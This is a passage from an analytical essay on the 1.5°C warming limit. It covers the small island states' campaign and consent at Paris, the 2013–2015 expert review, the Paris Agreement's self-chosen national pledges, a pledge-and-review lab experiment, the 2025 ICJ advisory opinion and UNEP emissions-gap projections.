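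The same arithmetic gives an eventual sea-level rise of about 3.5 metres at 1.5°C, which is still higher than most of the land on these atolls. A limit of 1.5°C would slow the rise and give people more time, but it probably wouldn't save the lowest islands permanently.

Some of the limit's strongest supporters concede much of this. In *Why 1.5C matters*, James Fletcher, Saint Lucia's environment minister at the Paris talks, and his science adviser there, the physicist Bill Hare, call 1.5°C "a survival threshold, not a cost-free limit". They write that the limit gave "at least some" AOSIS members a hope of surviving with most of their land intact.

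Later evidence also raises doubts about whether 1.5°C is safe. In JURIST's *‘Every fraction of a degree matters’*, the ice-sheet scientist Chris Stokes discusses a proposed limit of 1°C and says that it may already be too late for parts of West Antarctica and Greenland. In November 2025, AOSIS said that coral reefs were at a tipping point at 1.3°C (Jamaica Gleaner, 2025). If the limit has to be one that every state can survive, it should be lower than 1.5°C. Thomas's "well below 1.5" was closer to that requirement than the slogan's 1.5°C, which was already a compromise.

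The claim that the islands did little to cause the problem is much easier to defend. Ourbak and Magnan (2017), in *The Paris Agreement and climate change negotiations*, put the alliance's share of world emissions at only a few per cent. Some members, such as Singapore and Trinidad and Tobago, are fairly wealthy, but the atolls' contribution is tiny. This matters because people who take part in a risky activity can be said to have accepted some of its dangers, and Tuvalu has emitted too little to have accepted rising seas in this way.

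The islands' case depends mostly on the claim about consent. A mine owner may not flood the village downstream just because the ore is worth more than the houses. Burkett (2016), in *Reading Between the Red Lines*, points to two related ideas in international law: the rule against causing harm across borders and the principle that polluters pay. A strict rule against harm would stop the owner from flooding the village, whereas a rule that only made polluters pay would let the owner flood it and compensate the villagers. Compensation may be enough for a damaged harbour, but it probably can't make up for the loss of a country.

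### A veto for the most exposed

Taken literally, the consent rule gives a veto to any state that faces destruction and would rule out every realistic level of warming. The world had warmed by about 1°C by 2015, and Fletcher and Hare say that vulnerable nations were already suffering severely. A very low atoll could reasonably have refused any further warming. Since every tonne of carbon dioxide adds to the danger, respecting its refusal would have meant ending emissions everywhere at once. Ending them so suddenly would also have done terrible harm, much of it to poor people who had not consented to it.

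Somebody would also have to decide which states were exposed enough to hold the veto. A similar question came up in Paris, where other groups of countries wanted the agreement to name them as vulnerable. Ourbak and Magnan report that the small islands resisted this until the last hours, mainly to protect their preferential access to climate finance.

A weaker version of the rule is easier to defend. It would give the states most at risk a real say in the limit and require others to justify, and pay for, any loss they impose on them. The islands could then accept 1.5°C without believing it safe. But whether they had consented would depend on the other terms of the bargain as well as the limit itself.

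### Countries that needed room to grow

China and India could also complain about consent. Before Copenhagen, AOSIS and Tuvalu proposed cutting world emissions by 85 per cent from 1990 levels by 2050. In the earlier example, where the world emitted 100 tonnes in 1990 and developing countries emitted 40 of them, the proposal would leave 15 tonnes for the whole world. Even if industrial countries emitted nothing, developing countries would have to emit over 60 per cent less than in 1990. China and India had already refused to endorse the much weaker goal of halving world emissions.

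Morgan and colleagues report that the islands failed to persuade China and India to support a 1.5°C limit in Copenhagen. Hundreds of millions of Indians had no electricity at the time, and coal was the obvious way to supply it. They had also done little to cause climate change, and a strict limit could have kept them poor for longer. Poor countries with low emissions, such as Lesotho, had less to lose from a strict limit and more reason to support one.

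The islands' best reply is that money and technology can compensate countries for giving up coal, but nothing can replace a lost country. This is persuasive if somebody provides the money. The islands couldn't, so their case against the large developing countries depended on rich countries paying.

### How the number got into the Paris text

In September 2015, three months before the Paris conference, Tony Abbott, by then Australia's prime minister, refused to back 1.5°C at the Pacific Islands Forum, and the forum's declaration left it out. The limit was still undecided in October, when the draft agreement had three options in brackets: below 2°C, below 2°C or 1.5°C, and below 1.5°C. Negotiators had added the third option only that month.

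The consensus rule gave the islands some power. Their alliance included about a fifth of the UN's members, and a climate agreement that the most threatened countries refused to join would have looked absurd. But the islands stood to lose the most without an agreement, so they could not easily threaten to block one. They needed allies whom the big emitters would find hard to refuse.

Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, formed the High Ambition Coalition. During 2015 he held at least three secret meetings of foreign ministers from rich and poor countries, who wrote their sensitive messages by hand. Burkett's Wilson Center essay, *Small Island States and the Paris Agreement*, describes how the coalition grew from roughly 15 countries to more than 100, including the European Union and the United States. De Brum announced the coalition halfway through the Paris conference.

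He then persuaded Brazil to join, partly by finding wording on the temperature goal that it could accept. Brazil negotiated in a bloc with South Africa, India and China, and Morgan and colleagues say Brazil's support helped ensure that India and China would not veto the agreement. The coalition made it harder to present the dispute as one between rich and poor countries, because both were now asking for 1.5°C.

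The slogan helped win public sympathy. Caribbean artists promoted it, and a poster at the conference showed a girl up to her neck in the sea, with the slogan on a submerged sign behind her. Fletcher told The Voice (*1.5 to stay alive makes waves at COP21*, 2015), "We're not fighting for numbers, we're fighting for lives."

According to an article in The Conversation, about 114 governments supported 1.5°C by the middle of the conference, despite objections, especially from Saudi Arabia. Climate Analytics (2015), a research group that Hare founded and that had helped the islands, published the same article on its website, so the count comes from the islands' side. But Timothée Ourbak, who worked with the French presidency, also puts the number at over 100.

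Accounts close to the islands differ on what mattered most in securing the 1.5°C goal. Fletcher and Hare describe fierce negotiations that succeeded with strong French support and the backing of AOSIS and the least developed countries. *1.5 To Stay Alive* (Benjamin and Thomas 2019), written in January 2016, attributes the goal "mainly" to the expert review held under the Convention between 2013 and 2015.

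Fletcher (2021), in *The Battle for Small Island Developing States*, recounts how the French presidency asked him to chair talks on ambition in the second week. He had to act as a neutral facilitator on a question that affected his own region's survival. This role may have led him to credit the negotiators more than the review. Still, the review can't be the whole explanation, because its experts had reported by June and the October draft left the choice open. The review probably made 1.5°C respectable, and the coalition then made it hard to leave out.

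### The liability clause

The islands also wanted a separate article on "loss and damage", meaning harm from climate change that people cannot avoid or adapt to. Burkett calls this a red line for AOSIS. Rich countries, above all the United States, would not accept an article that opened the way to compensation claims.

With about 48 hours of talks left, The Nation's *In the Final Hours of the Climate Talks* reported that developing countries were under pressure to stop mentioning "liability and compensation" in exchange for including 1.5°C in the text. The magazine first wrote "loss and damage" and later corrected it. Burkett describes a different exchange, in which the islands got their article and the rich countries got the exclusion. Both accounts could be true, because negotiators were settling everything at once. But Fletcher and Hare mention no such trade for the temperature goal, so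 the claim of a direct exchange remains a press report.

The islands got Article 8 on loss and damage, but the accompanying COP decision states that the article "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". One option in a 10 December draft put this exclusion in the agreement itself but added that it would not prejudice existing rights under international law. The final version dropped the wording on existing rights and moved the exclusion into the decision, which has less legal force than a treaty.

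Burkett thinks the islands may have gained more than they lost, since a COP decision does not bind states unless the treaty gives it legal force. Fletcher had said during the talks that the islands believed they could already seek compensation under international law and did not want to give up any of those rights. In her Wilson Center essay, though, Burkett warns that a formal mechanism that excludes compensation might hinder future claims.

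Some Pacific leaders have since looked outside the treaty system for protection, according to *Recent Developments in International Climate Change Law* (Mead and Wewerinke, 2021). In 2026 AOSIS cited the International Court of Justice's recognition that states have legal obligations to protect the climate. That recognition helps the islands' legal case but does not by itself establish how much anyone owes them. Governments agreed in 2022 to create a fund for loss and damage, again without accepting liability.

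### Whether the islands consented

The islands had asked for "well below 1.5°C". In the Paris Agreement, "well below" applies to 2°C, and governments promise only to pursue "efforts" towards 1.5°C. They did acknowledge that the lower limit would "significantly reduce the risks and impacts of climate change". This was an important concession. States with almost no economic power had got nearly every government to recognise in writing that 2°C is more dangerous.

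Recognition is weaker than consent. The islands consented to the agreement in the legal sense, and Fiji and the Marshall Islands were the first two countries to ratify it. But consent normally counts for more when a person can refuse without ending up worse off, as when a patient turns down a risky operation and goes home. If the islands had refused to sign, emissions would have continued, probably with fewer restraints. Fa’amatuainu points out in *Negotiating the survival threshold* that even the pledges made for Paris put the world on course for at least 2.7°C by 2100. Signing was sensible, but it doesn't show that the islands considered 2°C tolerable.

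The terms were also poor by the weaker version of the consent rule. The islands had a real say and some recognition of their losses, but no right to compensation under the agreement and no way to force anyone to meet 1.5°C. Even the limit's legal status is disputed. Fletcher and Hare call it legally binding, while Benjamin and Thomas call it "aspirational". Only governments signed, and many of the people who may have to leave their islands were too young to have a say or not yet born.

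Island representatives were pleased with the outcome but had reservations. Feturi Elisaia, Samoa's ambassador to the UN, called the agreement "not a perfect one but a good foundation". Ian Fry, who negotiated for Tuvalu, thought it "a good outcome, albeit not a great one". In Inter Press Service's *Q&A* (2019), Fletcher gave climate action in the Caribbean, his own region, a C-minus and said that after Paris "we patted ourselves on our shoulders" and lost some of the enthusiasm.

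In their closing statement in Paris, the islands warned that history would judge governments by what they did afterwards. In September 2025 AOSIS and the least developed countries said that 1.5°C was "not a negotiating position, it is a red line", the Jamaica Gleaner reported. Two months later AOSIS complained that "many commitments have not been kept". The agreement the islands consented to in Paris included a promise by other countries to cut their emissions.

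## From guardrail to defence line: the 2013–2015 review

When governments adopted the 2°C limit in Cancún in 2010, they also agreed to review whether it was strict enough to prevent dangerous interference with the climate and whether countries were on course to stay below it. The review would also consider stricter limits, including 1.5°C. This commitment required little of governments in 2010 and made the 2°C limit easier for the island states to accept. But it meant that an official assessment of the limit would arrive in 2015, while negotiators were drafting the Paris Agreement.

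### Thirty-four hours of questions

The IPCC was due to finish its fifth assessment in time for the review, but the panel does not recommend limits, and governments have to approve its summaries. The draft of its coloured diagram of the reasons for concern had lines across it at 2°C and 4°C. In Yokohama, Japan, in March 2014, Saint Lucia asked for a line at 1.5°C. Others objected that such a line would prescribe policy. A compromise with lines at every half degree also failed, and governments approved the diagram without any lines.

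The COP had set up a different procedure in Doha in 2012, the Structured Expert Dialogue, co-facilitated by Andreas Fischlin of Switzerland and Zou Ji of China. According to UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015), it held four sessions between June 2013 and February 2015, all open to every party. Fifty-three experts gave presentations and another 20 joined the discussions. Thirty of the experts came from the IPCC, and others from bodies such as the World Health Organization, the World Bank and the Caribbean Community Climate Change Centre. Delegates asked about 260 questions and received more than 330 answers. The sessions lasted 34.5 hours in total, according to Fischlin and Zou's slides for the June 2015 talks, *Final report of the structured expert dialogue on the 2013−2015 review* (2015).

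Delegates could ask an IPCC author what a finding meant, and the answer, unlike the wording of an IPCC summary, did not need government approval. The co-facilitators wrote the final report themselves, with help from the Convention's secretariat, and condensed it into ten "messages". They acknowledged that it was not exhaustive and that nothing an expert said in the sessions took precedence over the IPCC's published findings. The dialogue applied existing science to the question of whether the limit was adequate, which the IPCC would not do. This made the result more useful to negotiators, but it was also easier to attack because no government had approved it.

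At the first session, Chris Field of the IPCC reminded delegates that defining danger involves value judgements. He suggested that they consider how much harm to avoid, in what kind of future world, with what probability, and for whom. The Cancún decision had set a temperature limit without specifying any of these.

One of the experts who gave evidence was Petra Tschakert, whom *Is the 1.5C global warming goal politically possible?* (Yeo, 2015) describes as a coordinating lead author of the IPCC's assessment. In Lima in December 2014 she had to explain what warming would mean for sustainable development. The IPCC's volume on impacts had no chapter on that, so she pieced together findings on livelihoods, migration and conflict. She could not say which communities would be in danger at 1.5°C and which only at 2°C, because the harm depends on poverty and exposure as well as temperature.

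Many delegates in Lima already knew the assessment well. They would cite a page and ask one of its authors to confirm what it said, which put the finding on the record of the review. Singapore asked a question intended to establish that some risks rated as moderate globally were already catastrophic in its region. The IPCC's experts were careful not to call any level of risk acceptable or unacceptable, but the World Health Organization's representative said that the effects on health were already unacceptable. By the end, few people in the room can have doubted what the evidence implied about 2°C.

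### What the experts reported

The world had warmed by about 0.85°C since 1880, and the experts described harm in every region. Climate change was holding back wheat and maize yields, damaging warm-water coral reefs and adding to losses from extreme weather. Many people were already unable to adapt to some of these effects. When asked whether current warming was safe, the experts replied that the answer depended on a value judgement, and that the warming might not be safe for a village already suffering severe impacts.

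Warming of 2°C would still be far better than the 4°C towards which the world was heading. But at 2°C, coral reefs, Arctic sea ice and many poor people with little ability to adapt would be at high risk. The experts expected high risks in some regions and vulnerable ecosystems as soon as warming passed 1.5°C.

There was less evidence about 1.5°C itself. The IPCC had assessed each major risk for the present, the near future, 2°C and 4°C, but not for 1.5°C. Its experts improvised by counting each step up the risk scale, for example from "very low" to "low", as one unit. By this measure, the key risks were on average half a unit higher at 2°C than at 1.5°C. This figure is hard to interpret because it could mean that half the risks rise by a full step or that all of them rise a little, and the steps may not be equal. The difference between 1.5°C and 2°C was clearest for the polar regions, high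 mountains, the tropics and low-lying coasts, and much harder to assess for farming and human societies.

The stricter limit also had drawbacks. Meeting it would require the same technologies as meeting 2°C, but countries would have to deploy them faster and at higher cost, and rely more on removing carbon dioxide from the air. The IPCC noted that some of the necessary policies might slow poverty reduction.

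The review also examined whether countries were on course to meet the 2°C limit and found that they were not. The pledges that followed Copenhagen and Cancún were more consistent with 3°C of warming than with 2°C. The UN Environment Programme estimated that emissions in 2030 would be 14 to 17 billion tonnes above a 2°C path.

Some delegates doubted whether temperature was the right measure. Carbon dioxide makes the oceans more acidic regardless of temperature, and sea level keeps rising long after warming stops. The co-facilitators concluded that a temperature limit "serves its purpose well", because further limits on acidity or sea level would only strengthen the case for fast emissions cuts. Governments could account for these effects by aiming lower than 2°C.

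### A line to hold

The co-facilitators' main advice was to stop treating 2°C as a guardrail, with safety on one side and danger on the other, and to call it a "defence line" or "buffer zone" instead. They argued that harm had already begun at less than half that level. Fischlin told Yeo that 2°C was "the really very last retreat that we defend at all costs", and that the goal was to keep warming as low as possible.

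The 2013–2015 review rejected a cruder version of the guardrail than the German council's, which had marked the most warming the council could justify. Describing the limit as a defence line restored a caution that had largely disappeared by the time 2°C reached the summit declarations.

Coral reefs show the difference this change makes. Suppose existing plans would let warming peak at 1.8°C, and closing some coal plants ten years early would hold it to 1.7°C. The experts thought that up to half of the world's reefs might survive at 1.5°C, and that the risk of mass bleaching would be very high at 2°C. Later estimates are more pessimistic, but they also show reefs faring worse as warming increases.

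A government that sees 2°C as a guardrail would regard both outcomes as within the limit. It has already agreed to tolerate the reef loss that comes with 1.8°C, so it can keep the coal plants open if closing them is expensive, and anyone who wants them closed has to make the case. A government that sees 2°C as a defence line would count the reefs lost at 1.8°C as a harm it ought to reduce, even though it has met the limit, so it should close the plants unless it has a good reason not to. If warming were heading for 2.1°C, both governments would agree they had to do more.

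In the language of safety regulators, warming below a guardrail is acceptable, while warming below a defence line is only tolerable.

"As low as possible" has no obvious stopping point. Closing coal plants costs money that could build hospitals, and a reluctant minister can always say that the government's existing plans are all that is possible. The experts offered no rule for deciding where to stop, saying that current knowledge could not determine the best balance between cutting emissions, adapting and living with the remaining damage. The defence line reflects harm more accurately than a guardrail, but it is a weaker test of whether governments have kept their word. Scientists can check, with some delay, whether warming has passed a guardrail, but they can't check whether governments tried hard enough if warming stopped at 1.8°C.

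### Bonn, June 2015

Negotiators discussed the findings during two weeks of talks in Bonn. The island states wanted a decision that 2°C was inadequate. Rueanna Haynes, a negotiator from Trinidad and Tobago who spoke for them, told Yeo that this inadequacy was the underlying message of the dialogue. Switzerland wanted the Paris deal to include the idea of a defence line. This was a more modest request because governments could acknowledge that 2°C was unsafe without promising to do anything further.

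Saudi Arabia led the opposition, with support from China and India. The Saudi delegation raised procedural objections, including one about the legal status of paper and digital documents, but few other delegations took these objections at face value. Oil and gas made up about half of the Saudi economy, and a 1.5°C limit would probably leave more of the country's oil in the ground. China and India feared an extra burden on countries that still needed to develop. In *2013-2015 review*, Chiew reports a more reasonable concern, that governments would pick the findings that suited them.

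Procedural objections were effective in delaying discussion of the dialogue's report. According to Third World Network, China argued that the parties had no basis for going through the text line by line because they had not settled whether they were writing a draft decision or merely conclusions. The session ended with two short sentences that acknowledged the report and put off further discussion until Paris. In the draft conclusions, UNFCCC's *The 2013–2015 review* (2015), the negotiating bodies "began their consideration" of the report. Saudi Arabia and China also had the words "final and factual" removed from the report's official description, which suggests that their delegates did not think it harmless.

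The opponents had kept any agreed finding about 2°C from reaching Paris, but the report was already public. Governments could quote it there, and campaigners could use it to question whether a country's pledge was enough.

### How much of it reached Paris

In Bonn, hardly anyone expected the limit to change. Christiana Figueres, head of the Convention's secretariat, told Yeo it would be very difficult for countries to commit to a specific temperature. Fischlin advised supporters of 1.5°C not to push too hard, "because otherwise they lose it forever", but the treaty adopted six months later included it.

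The three texts below show how the wording developed:

| Text | On 2°C | On 1.5°C |
|---|---|---|
| Cancún decision, 2010 | Hold warming "below" it | Consider it in the review |
| Dialogue's report, May 2015 | Keep warming "well below" it, as a buffer zone | Keep the option open for as long as possible |
| Paris Agreement, December 2015 | Hold warming to "well below" it | Pursue efforts to limit warming to it |

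The shared phrase "well below 2°C" suggests that negotiators took the words from the dialogue, but it doesn't prove it. The phrase is ordinary, and Grenada's prime minister had applied "well below" to 1.5°C in 2009. The structure of the Paris goal is better evidence. It has an upper limit that governments promise to stay well below and a lower one that they try to meet, which is roughly what the co-facilitators had recommended and differs from the single ceiling agreed in Cancún. However, the Agreement does not use the term "defence line", and "efforts" is weaker than "as low as possible".

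The dialogue contributed less to the adoption of the 1.5°C figure. Its co-facilitators had called the science on 1.5°C "less robust" and expected governments to go on considering it for some time, but the island states and the High Ambition Coalition got it into the Paris Agreement sooner. The dialogue probably helped them by making it hard to argue in Paris that 2°C was safe.

### The later reviews

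The co-facilitators had hoped that regular reviews would let governments adjust the limit as knowledge improved. The record so far is discouraging. Governments closed a second review in 2022 without changing the goal, although the evidence on 1.5°C was by then much stronger, largely because of the IPCC's 2018 special report.

The need for consensus helps explain this. The world had already warmed by more than 1°C, so a stricter limit would have been very hard to meet, and the big emitters would have rejected it, while the island states would have rejected a looser one. When any party can block a change, a review tends to leave the existing number in place whatever the evidence shows. The first review was unusual because governments were negotiating a new treaty at the same time and had to write down some temperature goal anyway.

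Carbon Brief lists a review of the long-term goal among the formal items at COP31 in Antalya in November 2026. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), an early draft of the proposed cover decision, expressed "deep concern" that peak warming would exceed 1.5°C. It also recognised that "every increment of warming" would add to the damage, which is the reasoning behind the defence line. Governments adopted no version of the text, so they left without a collective statement reaffirming the need to limit warming to 1.5°C, as Mail & Guardian points out. The goal in the Paris Agreement still remains in force, since it does not depend on each COP restating it.

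## A collective goal with self-chosen national contributions: the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement's temperature goal has been part of international law since the Agreement came into force on 4 November 2016. The Agreement binds its parties, but no party has a duty to achieve the goal. Each government chooses and publishes its own contribution. If the contributions are too small, other governments and the public can criticize them.

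### The wording of the goal

Article 2.1(a) sets the goal in a sentence with two parts: governments are to hold warming "well below 2°C", and they are to pursue "efforts to limit the temperature increase to 1.5°C". In the first part, governments promise a result, although the Agreement does not define "well below 2°C", which might mean 1.9°C or 1.7°C. The second part gives an exact figure, but governments promise only to try to meet it. A government could therefore try hard to limit warming to 1.5°C and still have kept its promise if the world passed that level.

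Lawyers read the sentence differently. Foster, in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, finds two temperature goals in it. Rajamani, in *International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations in the Paris Agreement*, thinks that on a plain reading "well below 2°C" is the agreed goal and 1.5°C a "reach goal". The sentence could also set a single goal expressed as a range. Warming that peaked at 1.7°C would fall within that range, but would meet only one of two separate goals.

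The sentence describes the Agreement's purpose, which the parties share, without mentioning any country. Article 4 sets out each party's duties.

### What each country has to do

Under Article 4, every party must "prepare, communicate and maintain" a nationally determined contribution (NDC), a climate plan that it sets for itself, and submit a new one every five years. It must also take domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" the plan. Lawyers call the first duty an obligation of result, because a party that submits nothing is in breach. The second is an obligation of conduct, which requires a party to try to achieve its plan.

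Article 4.3 adds that each new NDC "will" go further than the last and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition", in light of its responsibilities and circumstances. Rajamani counts eleven provisions in Article 4 that use "shall", the usual word for a legal duty, and three that use "will". She thinks negotiators chose these words deliberately, and she reads "will" as a prediction that also expresses a strong expectation.

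Suppose a country promises to cut its emissions by 20 per cent by 2035. If it never submits its plan, it breaks the Agreement, and a compliance committee takes up its case. The committee had taken up the cases of 171 parties by April 2025, according to Rajamani, but it is "non-adversarial and non-punitive" and cannot impose fines. If the country submits its plan and makes a real effort but cuts emissions by only 10 per cent, it faces no penalty.

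If the country had promised just 2 per cent, none of the Agreement's own bodies could have objected. Under the rulebook that governments adopted in 2018, the committee may not consider what an NDC contains. Technical experts check progress reports for clarity and consistency, but they "shall not" review whether an NDC is adequate. The country itself explains why it considers its plan fair and ambitious.

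Every five years the parties also hold a global stocktake to assess their collective progress towards the goal. At the end of the first, in Dubai in 2023, they found large gaps and called on countries to contribute to global efforts, such as tripling renewable energy capacity, in a "nationally determined manner". Under the rules, the stocktake cannot single out a country. The Convention's secretariat later reviewed 64 new NDCs and found that 88 per cent of the governments concerned said the stocktake had informed their plans. This is weak evidence that the stocktake led any of them to promise more, because it relies on the governments' own accounts.

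### A common limit without shares

In Paris, governments agreed on the limit and let each country decide its share of the effort. Ten households that share a well could do the same by agreeing how far the water may fall and letting each household decide how much to draw. They would probably agree quickly because nobody would have had to give anything up yet, but if the well later ran dry, each household could blame the others.

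The main argument for this design is that governments would not have agreed to anything stricter. Every formula for dividing the effort has large losers. Equal emissions per person would suit India and hurt the United States, while cuts in proportion to current emissions would favour countries that already emit a great deal. As in Copenhagen, leaving the shares open let governments accept a limit without settling that dispute. The two largest emitters were still defending this arrangement in 2024, in written submissions to the International Court of Justice. China called nationally determined action "the principal approach", and the United States said that countries had chosen it "almost universally".

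The argument against this approach is that nobody is answerable for the limit. Rajamani reports that governments use objective indicators "in self-serving ways" when they explain why their NDCs are fair. A populous country can truthfully point to its low emissions per person, and a small rich one to its tiny share of the world total. Every government could then keep its promise while the world missed the goal.

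The defenders are probably right about 2015, since governments could not have agreed on how to allocate shares. But governments could have left the shares open and still allowed experts to review whether an NDC was adequate. Experts could have reported that one country's plan looked weak beside those of similar countries without assigning it a share. Governments ruled out such reviews in a separate decision three years after Paris. The big emitters guard their freedom to set their own plans and might have rejected even that much scrutiny, but banning these reviews was less clearly necessary for an agreement than leaving the shares open.

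### Pledge and review in the laboratory

The designers of the Paris Agreement hoped that publicity would partly substitute for penalties, because governments would not want others to see them promise too little or break their word. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested this with 195 students in Magdeburg, the site of their earlier threshold games.

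The students played in groups of five. The chips worked as before, and each player had five black ones worth €0.10 and fifteen red ones worth €1. If the group gave 50 chips or fewer, each player lost €20. Each chip beyond 50 lowered the chance of that loss by two percentage points, down to zero if the group gave all 100.

This created the same free-rider problem as the uncertain thresholds in the earlier games. The group did best if all five players contributed all their chips, which left each with €24, but any single player did better by keeping the red chips. If nobody contributed, each player ended up with €14.50.

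The game followed the steps of the Paris process. Each player proposed a target for the group, and the median proposal became the target. Players then pledged individual amounts and contributed in two rounds. Nothing they announced was binding, but everyone could see what the others had proposed, pledged and given. In three of the four versions, players also graded one another from 1 ("very good") to 6 ("insufficient"), the scale used in German schools. They did so after the pledges, between the two rounds of contributions, or at the end. The grades did not affect payments.

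Without grading, the average group set a target of 84 chips, pledged 75 and gave 58, according to slides by Barrett (2015). In every version, pledges fell short of the target and contributions fell short of the pledges. The effect of review weakened at each step:

| | Effect of review |
|---|---|
| Targets | Players proposed about 13 chips more when grading came after the pledges or at the end |
| Pledges | Somewhat higher in all three versions, mainly because they followed the targets |
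| Contributions | No clear change in two versions; 19 per cent higher with grading at the end |

The 19 per cent increase would have cut the chance of the loss from 84 to 62 per cent, a worthwhile gain. But the two versions compared had only ten groups each, so a difference that large would turn up about one time in nine even if grading had no effect.

The grades may explain why review had so little effect. When players graded one another straight after the pledges, they rewarded large pledges because they had nothing else to judge. When they graded at the end, players who had pledged more got worse grades than others who contributed the same amount, but by then it was too late to change anything. Players also graded themselves more leniently than others did. In the version with grading at the end, they gave themselves an average of 2.4, a better grade than the 3.6 they received from the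 others.

A few free riders did much to lower group contributions. Eleven of the 39 groups gave at least 75 chips, and only one of these included anyone who started by giving five chips or fewer. The six groups that gave 50 or fewer averaged between one and two such players. Others who had been willing to contribute saw these low opening contributions and held back in the second round.

Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that real conditions favor cooperation any more than the experiment did. The students knew exactly what everyone had given, whereas governments state their pledges in different units and from different starting points, so it is hard to tell whether similar countries are making similar sacrifices. On the other hand, a grade from four strangers causes only mild shame, while governments also face pressure from newspapers and voters. The experiment gives little reason to expect review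 alone to close a large gap, but it does not show that review should be abandoned. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend adding agreements on particular gases or industries, where countries gain more from joining.

### How 1.5°C gained weight

In the decade after Paris, governments gave 1.5°C more prominence, largely because the IPCC reported in 2018 that 2°C would do noticeably more harm. In Glasgow in 2021, they resolved to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C. In Dubai two years later, they encouraged one another to submit NDCs "aligned with limiting global warming to 1.5°C". Rajamani counts four references to 1.5°C in the Glasgow decision, 12 in the Dubai decision and 13 in the 2025 Belém decision. In both Glasgow and Dubai, governments also reaffirmed the whole original goal, including "well below 2°C".

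These decisions gained new importance at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's highest court. According to Carbon Brief's *ICJ*, 27 students at the University of the South Pacific in Fiji began a campaign in 2019 to bring climate change before the court. The UN General Assembly eventually asked the court what states' obligations were, and the judges answered unanimously on 23 July 2025.

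The court found that 1.5°C was "the primary agreed temperature goal" under the Paris Agreement. Under the law of treaties, a later agreement between the parties about what a treaty means counts towards its interpretation, and the court treated the Glasgow and Dubai decisions as such agreements.

The court held that a party's discretion in preparing its NDC is "limited", and it read the "will" in Article 4.3 as imposing a duty. An NDC must be "capable of making an adequate contribution to the achievement of the temperature goal". Each party must do "its utmost", under a "stringent" standard of care that varies with its past emissions, level of development and national circumstances.

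Before the opinion, the country that promised a 2 per cent cut could say it had met its obligation by submitting a plan. On the court's reading, it is probably in breach if it could do much more. But the court did not divide the limit among countries or say how to weigh past emissions against development, so nobody can calculate from the opinion how much the country must cut.

### Doubts about the reasoning

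Rajamani, who was counsel for Vanuatu in the case, welcomes the result but finds parts of the reasoning weak. In her view, the Glasgow and Dubai decisions show governments taking 1.5°C more seriously, but not agreeing to drop "well below 2°C". The decision governments adopted in Belém, four months after the opinion, repeats the full original wording. She also thinks that reading "will" as a duty is inconsistent with the rest of Article 4. The requirement that an NDC be adequate is better founded, because the court also drew on climate science and the general duty of states to prevent harm.

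Judge Dire Tladi argued for 1.5°C on different grounds, saying that the Agreement relies on the best available science, which now indicates that 2°C is too dangerous to be the main target. This is more persuasive than the appeal to the two decisions, but it doesn't explain why the goal should stop at 1.5°C. The court recalled that even this much warming is not considered safe, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025).

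The court's approach may also make cautious governments less willing to accept bold phrases in COP decisions. Governments accept such phrases partly because they expect them to have little legal effect, and that expectation weakens if judges can later use the phrases to interpret a treaty.

### What an advisory opinion can do

An advisory opinion is not binding, but it is an authoritative statement of what existing law requires, and that law does bind states. Judges in other courts can rely on the opinion when deciding cases that end in enforceable orders.

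Some courts have already used the opinion. In January 2026 the Hague District Court cited it in a case brought by Greenpeace and eight citizens of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. The court ruled that the Netherlands was acting unlawfully and found that Dutch climate policy did not make an "equitable contribution" to limiting warming to 1.5°C. A Brazilian court also used the opinion in a case about licences for coal-fired power plants, but an appeal court overturned its ruling, and a decision on the merits is pending.

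The opinion has had less effect on the climate talks. The decisions from Belém do not mention it. Rajamani reports that most emission targets for 2035 are incompatible with 1.5°C, and that only small island states refer to the opinion in their recent NDCs. The Agreement's review bodies are still not allowed to judge what an NDC contains. A government is therefore most likely to have to defend its plan if its own courts are willing to hear challenges to the plan and it usually obeys their rulings.

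### What the pledges add up to

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the pledges with the goal every year. Its 2026 Emissions Gap Report, published in October, gives these projections, as reported in Último Segundo's *Emissões devem cair 18% até 2030 para frear aquecimento, diz ONU* (2026):

| If governments... | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| continue current policies | 2.8°C |
| carry out their unconditional NDCs | 2.7°C |
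| also carry out the NDCs that depend on conditions, such as foreign aid | 2.6°C |
| also meet their long-term net-zero targets | 2.1°C |

Even the last row misses "well below 2°C", and it relies on promises that are mostly not due for decades. These scenarios have wide margins of error, but the first three rows are far from the Paris goal.

The world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about the same as in 2024, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Fully implementing the new NDCs would lower this by 11 to 15 per cent by 2035. UNEP's most ambitious scenario requires a 45 per cent cut by the same year. Warming in this scenario peaks at 1.7°C to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100, which UNEP considers consistent with the Paris goal. In the report summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), the gap between the pledges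 and this scenario is 16 billion tonnes in 2035, and the gap to a scenario that keeps warming below 2°C is 6 billion. The Agreement does not assign any part of either gap to a particular country.

A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* had projected lower warming, of 2.3°C to 2.5°C, if governments carried out their NDCs. According to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*, Anne Olhoff, who worked on the report, attributes the increase to the American withdrawal and to upward revisions of past emissions.

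The United States left the Agreement lawfully, by giving notice, and faces no penalty. UNEP estimates that the reversal of American climate policy will add about 0.9 billion tonnes to world emissions in 2030 and 1.5 billion in 2035, and between 0.1°C and 0.2°C to projected warming. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's. Leaving the Agreement does not end every legal duty, because the ICJ also relied on a duty to prevent harm under customary law. That duty binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, though it is hard to see who would enforce it against the United States.

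The withdrawal also affected the measured gap between what governments have pledged and what their policies would deliver, which appeared to narrow in 2026. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) explains that this was largely because UNEP had replaced the American pledge in the total with current American policies. The United States therefore no longer added to the gap.

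By 9 November 2026, 163 parties had submitted new NDCs, according to the draft cover decision that the UNFCCC published during COP31. The draft would have asked governments to revisit and strengthen their plans before the second global stocktake, due in 2028, but the request lapsed when talks on the decision failed. National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030* reports that the IPCC's next assessment may not be ready in time for the stocktake.

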